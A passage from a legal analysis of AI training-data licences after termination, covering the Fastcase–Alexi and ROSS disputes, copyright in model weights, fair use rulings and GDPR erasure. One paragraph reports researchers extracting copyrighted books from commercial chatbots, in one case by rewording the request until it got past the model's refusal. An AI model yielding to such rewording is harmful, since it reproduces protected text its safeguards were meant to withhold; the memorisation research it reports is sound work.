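Fastcase's separate claim about copying and display has little to do with training. Alexi's memos originally linked to free copies of decisions on Fastcase's website, but the links expired after 90 days. In 2022 Alexi began showing the decisions' text on its own platform. Fastcase says Alexi kept a repository of millions of decisions for this purpose and let users share links with people who weren't customers. Alexi says a Fastcase executive approved the display over the phone, but Fastcase answers that the agreement required written consent.

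According to LawSites, Alexi also argues that storing the files was an unavoidable part of licensing a data feed, and that showing a cited decision isn't the same as publishing the database. The first argument is persuasive, because if "copy" covered every copy, Alexi would have breached the agreement by loading the files onto its computers. A large repository that customers can open is harder to defend, especially without written consent. But Alexi could fix that breach by going back to links, without changing its model.

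### Notice, delay and motive

Alexi argues that even if it broke the agreement, Fastcase didn't terminate the agreement properly. Fastcase's notice accused Alexi of offering a commercial product that competed with Fastcase. It didn't mention automated memos, the chat platform or the display of cases, all of which Fastcase raised later. Alexi compares this to *IP Global Investments America v. Body Glove IP Holdings* (2018), in which a licensor told a licensee only that it had failed to follow the "product approval process". A federal court in California held that the notice was too vague to give the licensee a chance to fix the problem, so the termination had no effect.

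Fastcase says it described the conduct clearly enough, waited the full 30 days, and got a refusal. Alexi's letter of 3 November weakens Alexi's position, because a developer that says it will continue exactly as before can't easily claim that a more detailed notice would have led it to change. But Alexi says Fastcase has since abandoned the notice's broad claim that any commercial product was a breach. If so, Alexi had no reason to cure that supposed breach, and Fastcase hadn't yet told it about the others. If the judge finds the notice defective, Fastcase may itself have broken the agreement by stopping the updates.

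Alexi also relies on the fact that Fastcase didn't object for nearly four years. In 2023 Fastcase named Doble to its annual list of legal innovators, the Fastcase 50, praising an AI tool trained on more than 30 million pairs of legal questions and answers. That September a vLex executive signed up for a trial and received a 29-page automated memo within hours. Alexi argues that this conduct shows what the agreement meant, and that Fastcase either waived its objections or can't fairly raise them after Alexi built its American business on the data. Fastcase says Alexi never told it about the change in its business or asked to renegotiate.

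The award makes it hard for Fastcase to claim that it didn't know about the training or that it always regarded training as forbidden. Because a licensor can accept one use of its data without accepting every later use, the award is much weaker evidence about the chat platform, which Alexi launched in January 2025, only about nine months before the notice.

Alexi explains the timing by saying that Clio wanted to remove a clause from the agreement. The clause lets any company that acquires Alexi buy Fastcase's entire archive of past decisions "with no restrictions", at a price the parties have redacted. On 30 June 2025, Clio agreed to buy vLex, including Fastcase, for $1 billion. Alexi says Clio discovered the clause just before signing. It also says that Fastcase's founder, Ed Walters, called Doble on 20 October, asked him to give up the purchase option for nothing and warned that there "would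 be trouble" if he refused. The notice of breach came a week later. Artificial Lawyer's *Fastcase (Part of Clio) Sues Alexi* (2025) included a statement from Doble making an early version of this argument.

Fastcase denies the story and says it wouldn't matter if it were true. It relies on *CorpCar Services Houston v. Carey Licensing* (2024), in which the highest local court in the District of Columbia held that a licensor could terminate for a licensee's material breach even if the breach was a pretext. The rule doesn't apply if the licensor caused the breach or prevented the licensee from performing. The case seems a serious obstacle for Alexi if Alexi did materially breach the agreement. But the evidence about Clio could still help show how the parties understood the agreement. If Fastcase was content with Alexi's product until Clio objected to an unrelated clause, that suggests Fastcase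 didn't consider the product a breach.

### The request to destroy the model

Besides an end to Alexi's access, Fastcase wants damages, Alexi's profits from the alleged misuse, and a permanent ban on selling any product or model derived "in whole or in part" from the data. It also wants Alexi to return or destroy the data and everything derived from it, including model weights and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages of text, so software can find passages with similar meanings). Alexi would have to certify that it had removed everything.

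The complaint cites no return-or-destroy clause for this request, so Fastcase may have to rely on the court's general powers, which a later section covers. In a footnote to its June 2026 brief, Fastcase conceded that training "in itself would not be a violation", provided that only Alexi's team used the resulting tool for research and for writing clients' memos. The complaint had listed training a commercial product among the breaches. The passage the footnote refers to is blacked out.

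If Alexi could lawfully train a model for its staff, a court could stop the breach by ordering Alexi to stop offering the model to customers, without necessarily requiring it to destroy the weights. Fastcase could argue that Alexi trained the model to sell to the public, or that Alexi can't be trusted to keep it internal. Both arguments require evidence about why Alexi trained the model and what it would do with it, and a finding that the chat platform broke the contract would not establish either point.

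It is also unclear whether the perpetual licence survives termination. Fastcase wants to stop Alexi keeping the data "for any purpose", which implies that Alexi can no longer use it even for internal research. Alexi could point out that the restrictions on use survive termination, and argue that they would have little purpose if all use had to stop. Fastcase could reply that the restrictions only control any copies that remain. Fastcase's reading is plausible, but it makes the licence perpetual only if Alexi never commits a material breach.

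The option to buy the archive complicates the request too. According to Alexi, Fastcase now accepts that the option survives termination. A company that acquired Alexi might therefore be able to buy the same decisions free of restrictions and train a new model on them, even after a court had made Alexi destroy the old one. Alexi would still lose time and money, but destroying the model might not keep the data from a competitor for long.

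Judge Leon set the motions for argument on 8 July 2026. No ruling appears to have become public by early December. The motions concern only liability on the contract and related claims, so even a complete win for Fastcase at this stage wouldn't decide damages or whether Alexi must destroy its model.

### ROSS asks for its updates back

ROSS Intelligence sold an AI legal research service until January 2021, when it closed during a copyright lawsuit by Thomson Reuters (covered in the next section). In September 2017, it licensed court decisions from Casemaker, which later merged with Fastcase. *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that ROSS paid $900,000 for the database and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. By Clio's account, the database licence was perpetual. The update licence lasted three years and renewed automatically unless ROSS gave notice to end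 it.

ROSS lost access to the updates when its service closed. Nine days later, a Fastcase executive emailed ROSS's co-founder Andrew Arruda that she expected Fastcase to "pause invoicing", and asked if he agreed. Arruda answered that things were "on pause for now". In June 2026 he told Clio's chief executive, Jack Newton, that ROSS was restarting, and asked how much it owed and what the updates would now cost.

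ROSS says that the emails paused the agreement by mutual consent and that the updates licence kept renewing, most recently in 2026, and now runs until 2029. It says it expected to pay the arrears when it reopened, and that Fastcase can't agree to stop sending bills and then treat non-payment as a breach. Clio says the emails dealt only with invoices and that only a signed document can change the contract. It alleges that ROSS had already stopped paying by mid-2020 and then said nothing about resuming for more than five years. ROSS points to nine wire transfers from 2019 and 2020, but Clio says they paid for a separate licence covering statutes and regulations.

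ROSS can reasonably use the emails to answer a complaint about invoices it never received, but they are weaker evidence that Fastcase promised to keep the data available indefinitely. ROSS needs to show that the agreement kept renewing while delivery and payment were paused, and a short exchange about invoicing does little to show that. If Clio can prove that ROSS stopped paying before the exchange, ROSS's position is weaker still.

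ROSS seems to have a stronger argument about notice than Alexi does. ROSS says Clio had to give it 30 days to cure any breach. When Newton sent a notice on 24 September 2026, while maintaining that he didn't have to, Arruda offered to pay the same day and asked for an invoice, which Clio refused to send. Money can cure a missed payment, and six years of updates would cost $300,000 at the contract rate. Clio answers that such a long period without payment excused it from performing, whether or not anyone had formally cancelled the agreement.

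On 22 October 2026 Clio asked a federal court in Virginia to declare that it doesn't have to restart the updates. Ambrogi notes that Clio did not challenge whatever rights ROSS still has in decisions delivered before the shutdown. Clio isn't asking ROSS to delete the old files, but that doesn't mean it has agreed to let ROSS train any model on them.

### Future supply and data already delivered

The ROSS dispute is about whether Clio must deliver more data. If Clio wins, it can keep the feed switched off, and nobody has to inspect ROSS's computers or work out what a model learned from the decisions already delivered. Fastcase has already stopped supplying Alexi, but it also wants to control what Alexi does with the data it received. To do that, Fastcase needs a legal basis for ending Alexi's permission to use the data and a remedy that covers the stored copies, the embeddings and the weights.

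A court could accept some of these claims and reject others. It could find that Fastcase was entitled to stop sending decisions in December 2025, but that Alexi may keep its model for staff use. The division is clearer in the ROSS contract, under which ROSS paid once for a permanent licence to the database and agreed to pay every year for updates. ROSS's failure to pay for updates therefore doesn't obviously end its right to the database.

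Losing the updates can seriously damage a legal research company even if it keeps everything else. If its licence permits, ROSS could train a model on decisions up to January 2021, and the model could learn a lot about how judges reason. But a lawyer couldn't safely rely on that model for current law without another source of decisions, because a court might have overruled one of the older decisions in 2024. Alexi has had the same problem with Fastcase's data since December 2025, and it describes the daily updates as the central part of what it was buying.

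A licensor of novels would have much less power over a developer after delivering the files. A novel from 2020 is as useful for training in 2026 as it was when the publisher delivered it, so ending deliveries wouldn't make the existing model out of date. The publisher would need a right to stop the developer from using what it already had.

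## Whether a model infringes copyright once permission is gone

Copyright law may give a licensor that right even if the contract doesn't. But copyright covers only certain acts. In the United States, these are mainly copying, adapting, distributing, and publicly performing or displaying a work, and they don't include profiting from what a model learned from a book. Other countries have similar lists.

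The publisher in the opening case allowed the developer to copy its archive for training, and the end of the licence doesn't make those copies unlawful retroactively. To show infringement, the publisher therefore has to identify something that the developer did without the necessary permission after the licence ended. An owner is in a stronger position if somebody else licensed its work without authority, because the owner never permitted the training copies.

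### Which act after withdrawal could infringe

| What the developer does after withdrawal | The licensor's argument | The developer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the files | Backups and transfers make new copies | Leaving a file where it is copies nothing |
| Runs the model | Loading the weights copies any work they contain | The weights don't contain the work |
| Gives the weights to others | This distributes any passages the model has memorised | The weights don't contain the work |
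| Produces outputs | An answer that repeats a protected passage is a new copy | The answer repeats only facts, ideas or style |
| Trains another model | Training copies the archive again | Fair use or a mining exception allows it |

In the United States, possessing a file doesn't by itself infringe copyright, because the owner's exclusive rights don't cover possession. But companies rarely keep a file without copying it, whether in a backup or a move to a new storage system, and those copies can infringe. A licensor with a return-or-destroy clause will still usually prefer to rely on the clause, since it then doesn't have to prove when anyone made a copy.

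Running a model always involves copying its weights, because each server loads them from storage into the memory of its chips. American courts have long treated a program loaded into memory as a copy if it stays there for more than a moment, and Blizzard relied on that rule in the Glider case. Weights can stay loaded for weeks. If they contain one of the publisher's novels, the developer makes a new copy of the novel each time it starts a server, and a licence that ended last year doesn't cover that copy. Otherwise, starting a server copies nothing that belongs to the publisher.

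### Munich and London on whether weights contain a copy

Two European courts considered this question within a week of each other in November 2025, and reached different results.

The German music royalty society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich* names "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken" among them. GEMA said GPT-4 and GPT-4o had stored the lyrics in their weights. OpenAI answered that the models reflect statistical patterns and don't store specific texts.

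The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November. Users had typed simple requests and received large parts of the lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so they concluded that the models had memorised them. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court treated fixing the lyrics in the model as itself a reproduction, and the chatbot's answers as further infringements. EU law covers copies made "by any means and in any form", so GEMA didn't have to identify which of the model's parameters held a verse. The court held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the answers because such simple prompts had produced them.

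The judges ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. They accepted that a developer can't easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports. The summary lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling isn't final.

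Jakub Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by applying it to memorisation that is only a side effect of training. The objection seems weak on whether a copy exists, because a copy usually counts under copyright law whether or not anyone meant to make it. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* found some of the court's reasoning helpful and some unconvincing.

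GEMA had never licensed the lyrics to OpenAI for training, so the court didn't have to consider a licence that had ended. A developer that trained with permission could argue that any copy in its weights was lawful when it was made, and that leaving it there isn't a new reproduction. The licensor could best reply by pointing to what the developer did later, such as loading the weights onto more servers and letting the model repeat the text to customers.

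In the London case, Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Its main remaining copyright claim was about importing the finished model.

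UK law prohibits people from importing or distributing an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. In the High Court on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an "article". But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that a model which has never stored or reproduced the photographs isn't one. In December she gave Getty permission to take this point to the Court of Appeal.

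The Munich judges had seen a chatbot recite the lyrics, while the claimant in London accepted that the model held no copies. The London case might have gone differently with different evidence. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested an earlier version of Stable Diffusion on 350,000 images that appeared repeatedly in its training data. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and found about a hundred of the originals, nearly unchanged. The proportion is tiny, but a photographer who owned one of those pictures could have asked the judge to decide whether a model that stores a work is an infringing copy.

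Getty's argument would also be less useful to a former licensor, even if the Court of Appeal accepts it. The argument applies only if training the model in the UK would have been unlawful. A developer that trained under a licence covering the UK could answer that the training would have been lawful there too.

### What extraction tests can prove

If memorisation decides the case, the licensor has to show that a particular model memorised its particular works. Researchers have developed tests for this. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely each model was to continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

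P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token (a word or part of a word), p₂ the probability it gives to the correct second token after that one, and so on. To have a 50% chance of producing a whole 50-token passage, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. A model that had learned only an author's style would almost never assign probabilities that high to 50 tokens in a row.

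Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed that 50% threshold for passages making up 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was only 0.13%. The strength of the evidence from a single model can therefore vary greatly between authors. A publisher that licensed 10,000 books shouldn't assume that the test results for its bestseller apply to the rest.

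Cooper and colleagues could calculate these probabilities because Meta had released the weights. Outsiders can test most commercial models only by prompting them, and the developer's output filters may block the answers. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models this way in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They asked each model to continue a short passage from the opening of a book, then kept asking it to go on, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly identical stretches.

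Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, both without any trick to get past their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%, but only after the researchers varied the opening request until one version got through. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and returned 4% before refusing to continue. All four companies have since released newer models, and their percentages may be quite different.

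GPT-4.1's weights may have held more of the book than the 4% extracted, because a refusal can hide memorised text. The Claude result is good evidence that the weights contained the book, which would help a licensor that objects to the developer copying the weights. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would be liable for the output, since the Munich court held OpenAI responsible partly because ordinary users could get the lyrics with simple prompts.

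Courts haven't set a percentage above which weights count as a copy. The tests also don't measure how much each match matters, which a judge needs to know. Fifty tokens is roughly 40 words, and a match of that length might be a famous quotation or a standard legal notice. But one complete poem would matter even if the model couldn't otherwise reproduce the collection it came from. A licensor should show the judge the matching passages as well as the percentage.

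### Fair use as a fallback

An American developer may still have a fair use defence if its weights contain passages from the archive, or if it wants to train on the archive again. Fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative" (roughly, whether it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original).

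Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative." The authors hadn't claimed that Claude's answers copied their books. Alsup also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, since it destroyed the paper copies and replaced them with digital ones. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and meant to keep them permanently, whether or not it trained on them. He held that building this library wasn't fair use, and that buying a book later wouldn't excuse having taken it earlier. Anthropic later settled.

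In *Bartz*, Alsup considered the training and the library separately, so a developer whose licence has ended might have a good defence for training on the archive but a poor one for keeping it indefinitely. The ruling leaves a former licensee's position unclear. Unlike a pirate, it got the files from the publisher, but it didn't buy them, so it can't easily compare itself to someone who scans books they own.

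Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including the author of *Sandman Slim*. He agreed that the training was highly transformative, but thought that training without permission would still be unlawful in many cases. He was mainly worried that a model trained on books can produce huge numbers of competing books, which would reduce sales of the originals even if the model never copies a sentence. The authors lost because they had hardly any evidence that this was happening to them. Meta's expert also could not get any of the company's models to produce more than 50 words from their books. This fits the extraction results, in which *Sandman Slim* scored 0.13%.

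Chhabria's theory might fit a publisher of romance novels or travel guides, because readers could replace those books with generated ones. Alsup rejected much the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write produces too many competing authors.

### The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had licensed court decisions from Casemaker, but it had no permission to train on the editorial work of its competitor Westlaw, whose owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused to license it. Bibas (2025), the lower-court judge, rejected the fair use defence after largely declining to decide the issue in 2023. The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026.

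The dispute is about headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for each point of law in a decision. ROSS wanted a search engine that would answer a plain-language question with relevant passages from decisions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". According to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the memo writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes.

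ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote, but the court considered this a slight difference at most. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build a product that helps people find the law, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court treated the other factors. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which helped ROSS a little. ROSS had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges regarded each one as a complete work and thought ROSS hadn't needed any of them. On market harm, they found that ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. It had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

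ROSS also relied on cases that let software companies copy code to make their programs work together. The court found those cases different because ROSS could have written its questions from the judicial decisions themselves, and had used the headnotes to save effort. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it said. A developer that keeps training on an archive after its licence ends would face the same objection if it could get similar material elsewhere.

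Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes that the headnotes deserved protection. It argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. There may be only a few ways to summarize a judge's point of law. The court found that the headnotes show enough creativity, but it left open whether a headnote that repeats the judge's exact words would qualify. The merger objection would matter much less to a publisher of novels.

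The ruling's effect on chatbots is disputed. ROSS's search engine created no new text, as the court noted. The law firm Klehr Harrison, writing about the 2025 ruling in *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*, expected generative AI companies to argue that they copy to build a new technology, not to compete with the owners. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the opposite view for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The ruling seems most dangerous for a developer that trains on a licensor's archive and then sells its customers a replacement for it. A general chatbot that learned grammar and facts from the same archive is closer to the models in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The decision binds only the federal courts within the Third Circuit, which does not include California or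 New York, where many of the large AI lawsuits are.

In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that governments had written into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the owner of those standards hadn't proved that UpCodes was taking over its market. Thomson Reuters had much better evidence of this against Ross, and a former licensor will probably need some too.

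ROSS asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had "asked the wrong question" at every step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that ROSS plans to go to the U.S. Supreme Court. ROSS normally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court accepts few such requests.

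### Whether having paid for a licence weakens the defence

A developer that once paid for training rights has shown that they are for sale and that it could afford them. The licensor can then argue that unpaid training costs it the next licence fee, which is a loss under the fourth fair use factor.

There is precedent for this argument. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled on photocopies of journal articles that scientists at the oil company Texaco had made for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as market harm, partly because companies could already buy photocopying licences through a central agency. Judge Bibas applied similar reasoning to AI in 2025. The law firm Klehr Harrison called this recognition of a market for AI training licences "very useful to plaintiffs". The U.S. Copyright Office also concluded, in its study of AI training, that the fourth fair use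 factor will count against unlicensed training where licences are available.

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees for training as market harm because they considered the argument circular. An owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit based its finding of market harm on competition with Westlaw, which avoids this circularity.

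A developer can also explain why it paid. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that the rap group 2 Live Crew hadn't hurt its fair use defence by asking to license the song it parodied, since the request might have been an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. A developer could likewise say it paid to avoid a lawsuit. It might also have been buying something other than copyright permission, such as clean files, regular updates or access to material behind a paywall. Alexi, for example, paid Fastcase for court decisions, which aren't protected by copyright.

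The photographer Lynn Goldsmith won a case that comes closer to an expired licence. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use her portrait of the musician Prince as an artist's reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made further versions. In 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to Condé Nast, which publishes *Vanity Fair*, for $10,000 and paid Goldsmith nothing. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the first fair-use factor favoured her. The 1984 licence didn't decide the matter by itself, but it helped show that magazines pay photographers for this kind of use.

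An old licence therefore probably hurts a developer more as evidence of a licensing market than as an admission that it needed permission. The harm is greatest when the new use closely matches the one the developer paid for. If a developer paid $5,000 a book to train one model and then trains its successor on the same books without paying, the publisher can tell the judge exactly what it lost. A developer that licensed articles for retrieval and now relies on fair use for training can argue that it never bought training rights.

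Fair use also defends only against the copyright claim. A developer that promised to switch off its model when the licence ended could still face a claim for breach of contract. It could argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract term that merely repeats copyright protection, but a promise to stop using a product goes further than copyright does.

### The European mining exception and late opt-outs

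EU law has a list of specific exceptions to copyright rather than a general fair use defence. The important one here is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining (using software to analyse text or data for information such as patterns and trends). The user must have lawful access to the works, and the owner must not have reserved its rights. For works on the open web, owners are supposed to reserve their rights in a form that software can read.

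The Munich court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing and analysing training data. It held that the exception doesn't cover memorised lyrics in the finished model, because by then the developer has kept the work itself as well as information about it. Wyczik objects that this undermines the exception's purpose, since some memorisation is hard to avoid in training. That is a fair practical point, but the directive allows copying for the sake of analysis, and analysing a song doesn't seem to require a model that can reproduce its lyrics.

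A reservation made after training probably doesn't affect copies that a developer has already made lawfully. Article 4 doesn't say so directly, but it makes the exception depend on whether the owner has reserved its rights, and the natural time to check is when someone makes the copy. A Hamburg appeals court took this approach in December 2025 in a case about a photograph in the LAION image dataset. It looked at 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and found that the photographer hadn't shown that software could read the photo agency's reservation at that time.

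Suppose a news site changes its robots.txt file in May 2026 to refuse AI crawlers. A developer that copied the site in April doesn't have to withdraw its model because of the change. If the developer crawls the site again in June, no copyright exception covers the new copies. Using the April files to train a new model in June is harder to classify. The developer could say it is still mining files it holds lawfully. The publisher would answer that converting and loading the files for the new run makes new copies after the publisher opted out. The publisher's answer fits the wording of the exception better, because each of those copies needs its own exception.

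If the Munich court is right, a late reservation makes little difference to memorised passages, because the exception never covered them and the developer needed permission even if the owner never opted out.

The directive also lets companies keep their copies only for as long as is necessary for text and data mining, and German law adds that they must then delete them. Neither sets a fixed period. A developer that has finished training might want to keep the dataset to investigate errors or answer a lawsuit, but it would have to explain why those purposes count as mining. Research organisations have more freedom under a separate exception, which lets them keep copies securely to verify their results.

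A European developer whose licence has ended can use Article 4 instead only if it still has lawful access. If the archive is behind a paywall and the subscription has ended, the developer can't copy it again. The licence may also have contained a reservation of rights, which the directive's introduction says owners can make by contract. The directive stops contracts from overriding the exception for research organisations, but it doesn't give commercial developers the same protection, so a clause against "text or data mining after expiry" is likely to be enforceable against them.

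A Hungarian court referred several of these questions to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in *Like Company v. Google* (case C-250/25). A Hungarian news publisher had sued because Google's chatbot gave a detailed summary of one of its articles. The Hungarian judge asked whether training a chatbot reproduces works, whether the mining exception covers it, and whether the company is responsible when an answer contains a publisher's text. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), the Munich court mentioned the Hungarian case, which was then pending, but decided not to refer its own. The Court of Justice's interpretation binds every national court in the EU, including the one hearing OpenAI's appeal.

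## Deletion demands under privacy and consumer protection law

A copyright claim belongs to whoever owns the work, but an archive of journalism, forum posts or photographs also contains information about people who own none of the material. A publisher can't sign away those people's rights by licensing the archive.

Suppose the archive in the opening case includes a 2014 local news story that names a baker who had depression after her shop failed. The publisher could license the article to the developer without asking her. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people, she may be able to make the developer erase what it holds about her. Her claim doesn't depend on the contract, so she can ask while the licence is running or years after it ends.

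Bouché and Steketee (2026), in *Journalism as Data*, examine how the GDPR applies to licences between news publishers and AI developers, which it covers whenever either company is based in the EU and in some other cases. They argue that a developer training on licensed articles is a "controller", meaning that it decides why and how to use the personal data and is responsible for that use, while the publisher is responsible only for what it does up to the transfer. If the developer uses the articles for retrieval instead, they think the two companies are joint controllers, and each can be liable for all of the damage. In both cases, a person named in an article can send a deletion request directly to the developer.

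### From legal basis to erasure

The developer needs a legal basis for using the baker's data. The GDPR lists six, and Bouché and Steketee think that only consent and "legitimate interests" could fit these deals. Consent is impractical because the developer would have to find and ask everyone the archive mentions. Agreeing to be interviewed by a journalist doesn't amount to consenting to a developer training a model on the interview.

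To rely on legitimate interests, a developer must have a lawful and genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators who enforce the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that building a conversational assistant may qualify as a legitimate interest, but a footnote says that processing that violates intellectual property rights may not. A developer that keeps copying an archive after its licence ends, with no copyright exception to rely on, could therefore lose its legal basis under privacy law too. The baker would then have a privacy complaint because the publisher's licence had ended, although a footnote is weak support for this argument.

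Bouché and Steketee doubt that training on licensed news can pass the other two parts of the test. If the developer wants its chatbot to report news accurately, it can use retrieval without putting personal data into the weights. If it wants a better model in general, it may need to train, but they think the balance then favours people like the baker. The model may store her story permanently, correcting the article later won't correct the model, and she had no reason to expect a local report to be used in training. They conclude that legitimate interests can support retrieval but not training.

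The regulators Bouché and Steketee cite are more permissive. The EDPB wants a case-by-case assessment. The Dutch authority calls legitimate interests the "only possible basis" for training foundation models (large general-purpose models), provided the developer meets the GDPR's other requirements. The French authority accepts this basis even if the developer doesn't yet know exactly how it will use the model. Bouché and Steketee's conclusion seems too broad, because it treats memorisation as a near-certain result of training, and a model may retain nothing of a story that appeared once in its training data. But they also cite research suggesting that models are especially prone to memorise names and other uncommon sequences. That is a reason to replace names with invented ones before training, which the EDPB lists as a possible safeguard.

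The baker's illness raises another problem, because the GDPR generally prohibits using data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects unless a further exception applies. Legitimate interests doesn't count as one. There is an exception for information people have made public themselves, which the developer could argue applies if she described her depression in an interview, but not if a neighbour told the reporter. Another exception, for substantial public interest, has been applied to search engines by the Court of Justice, and the Dutch authority doesn't rule out applying it to AI developers in future.

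The baker's next step depends on the developer's legal basis for using her data. If that basis is her consent, she can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but the developer has to erase the data it still holds unless it has another basis for keeping it. If the developer relied on legitimate interests, she has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, such as a chatbot mentioning her illness to people who might employ her. The developer must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It is unsettled whether the cost of retraining a model would be a compelling ground.

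A developer may have to erase personal data if someone successfully objects or withdraws consent, or if the developer is found to have used the data unlawfully or to no longer need it. The last ground matters when a licence has ended, because a developer that has finished training and can't use the archive again will struggle to explain why it still needs the baker's story. Exemptions cover freedom of expression and information, legal obligations, legal claims, and some archiving and research. For instance, a developer that a publisher is suing may have to keep the dataset as evidence, even while people named in it are asking for deletion.

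### Whether the journalism exemption passes to the developer

If the baker asked the newspaper to delete its article, she might well fail. Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to exempt journalism from many of the regulation's rules where this is necessary for freedom of expression. The Court of Justice defines journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium, including for profit. A developer might therefore argue that licensed articles are still journalism when it trains a model on them.

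Bouché and Steketee reject that argument because the exemption depends on the purpose of the processing, not on where the text came from. A developer training a general model uses news articles as good examples of language, and the resulting model could serve any industry. Bouché and Steketee think retrieval, by contrast, might qualify because the chatbot passes on the news as news, particularly if the publisher's editors helped decide on the deal. They think fine-tuning for a specific journalistic task, such as summarising articles, might also qualify.

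Their distinction seems right for general models. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that Google couldn't use the journalism exemption for its search engine, even though the engine helped people find news. In that case a Spanish newspaper kept an old notice about a man's debts online, while Google had to remove the link from searches for his name. Similarly, the baker's story could stay on the newspaper's website while the developer deletes its copy.

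The journalism exemption also varies between countries. Dutch law frees journalists from many GDPR duties but still requires them to have a legal basis. Some German states waive that requirement too, but Italy's privacy code doesn't seem to. Even a retrieval service that counts as journalism may therefore have different duties in Munich and Milan.

A developer that doesn't qualify for the journalism exemption can still rely on the erasure rules' exemption for freedom of expression and information, which isn't limited to journalists. That would be a good argument for keeping a report of a minister's corruption trial, but not for keeping a private person's medical history.

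### When the weights contain personal data

The baker's right to make demands about the weights, and not only the stored files, depends on whether the weights contain personal data. The Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board, which adopted its opinion on 17 December 2024. The opinion guides national regulators, but courts can disagree with it.

The EDPB rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists of numbers. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and people may be able to get it out. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data:

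- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model;
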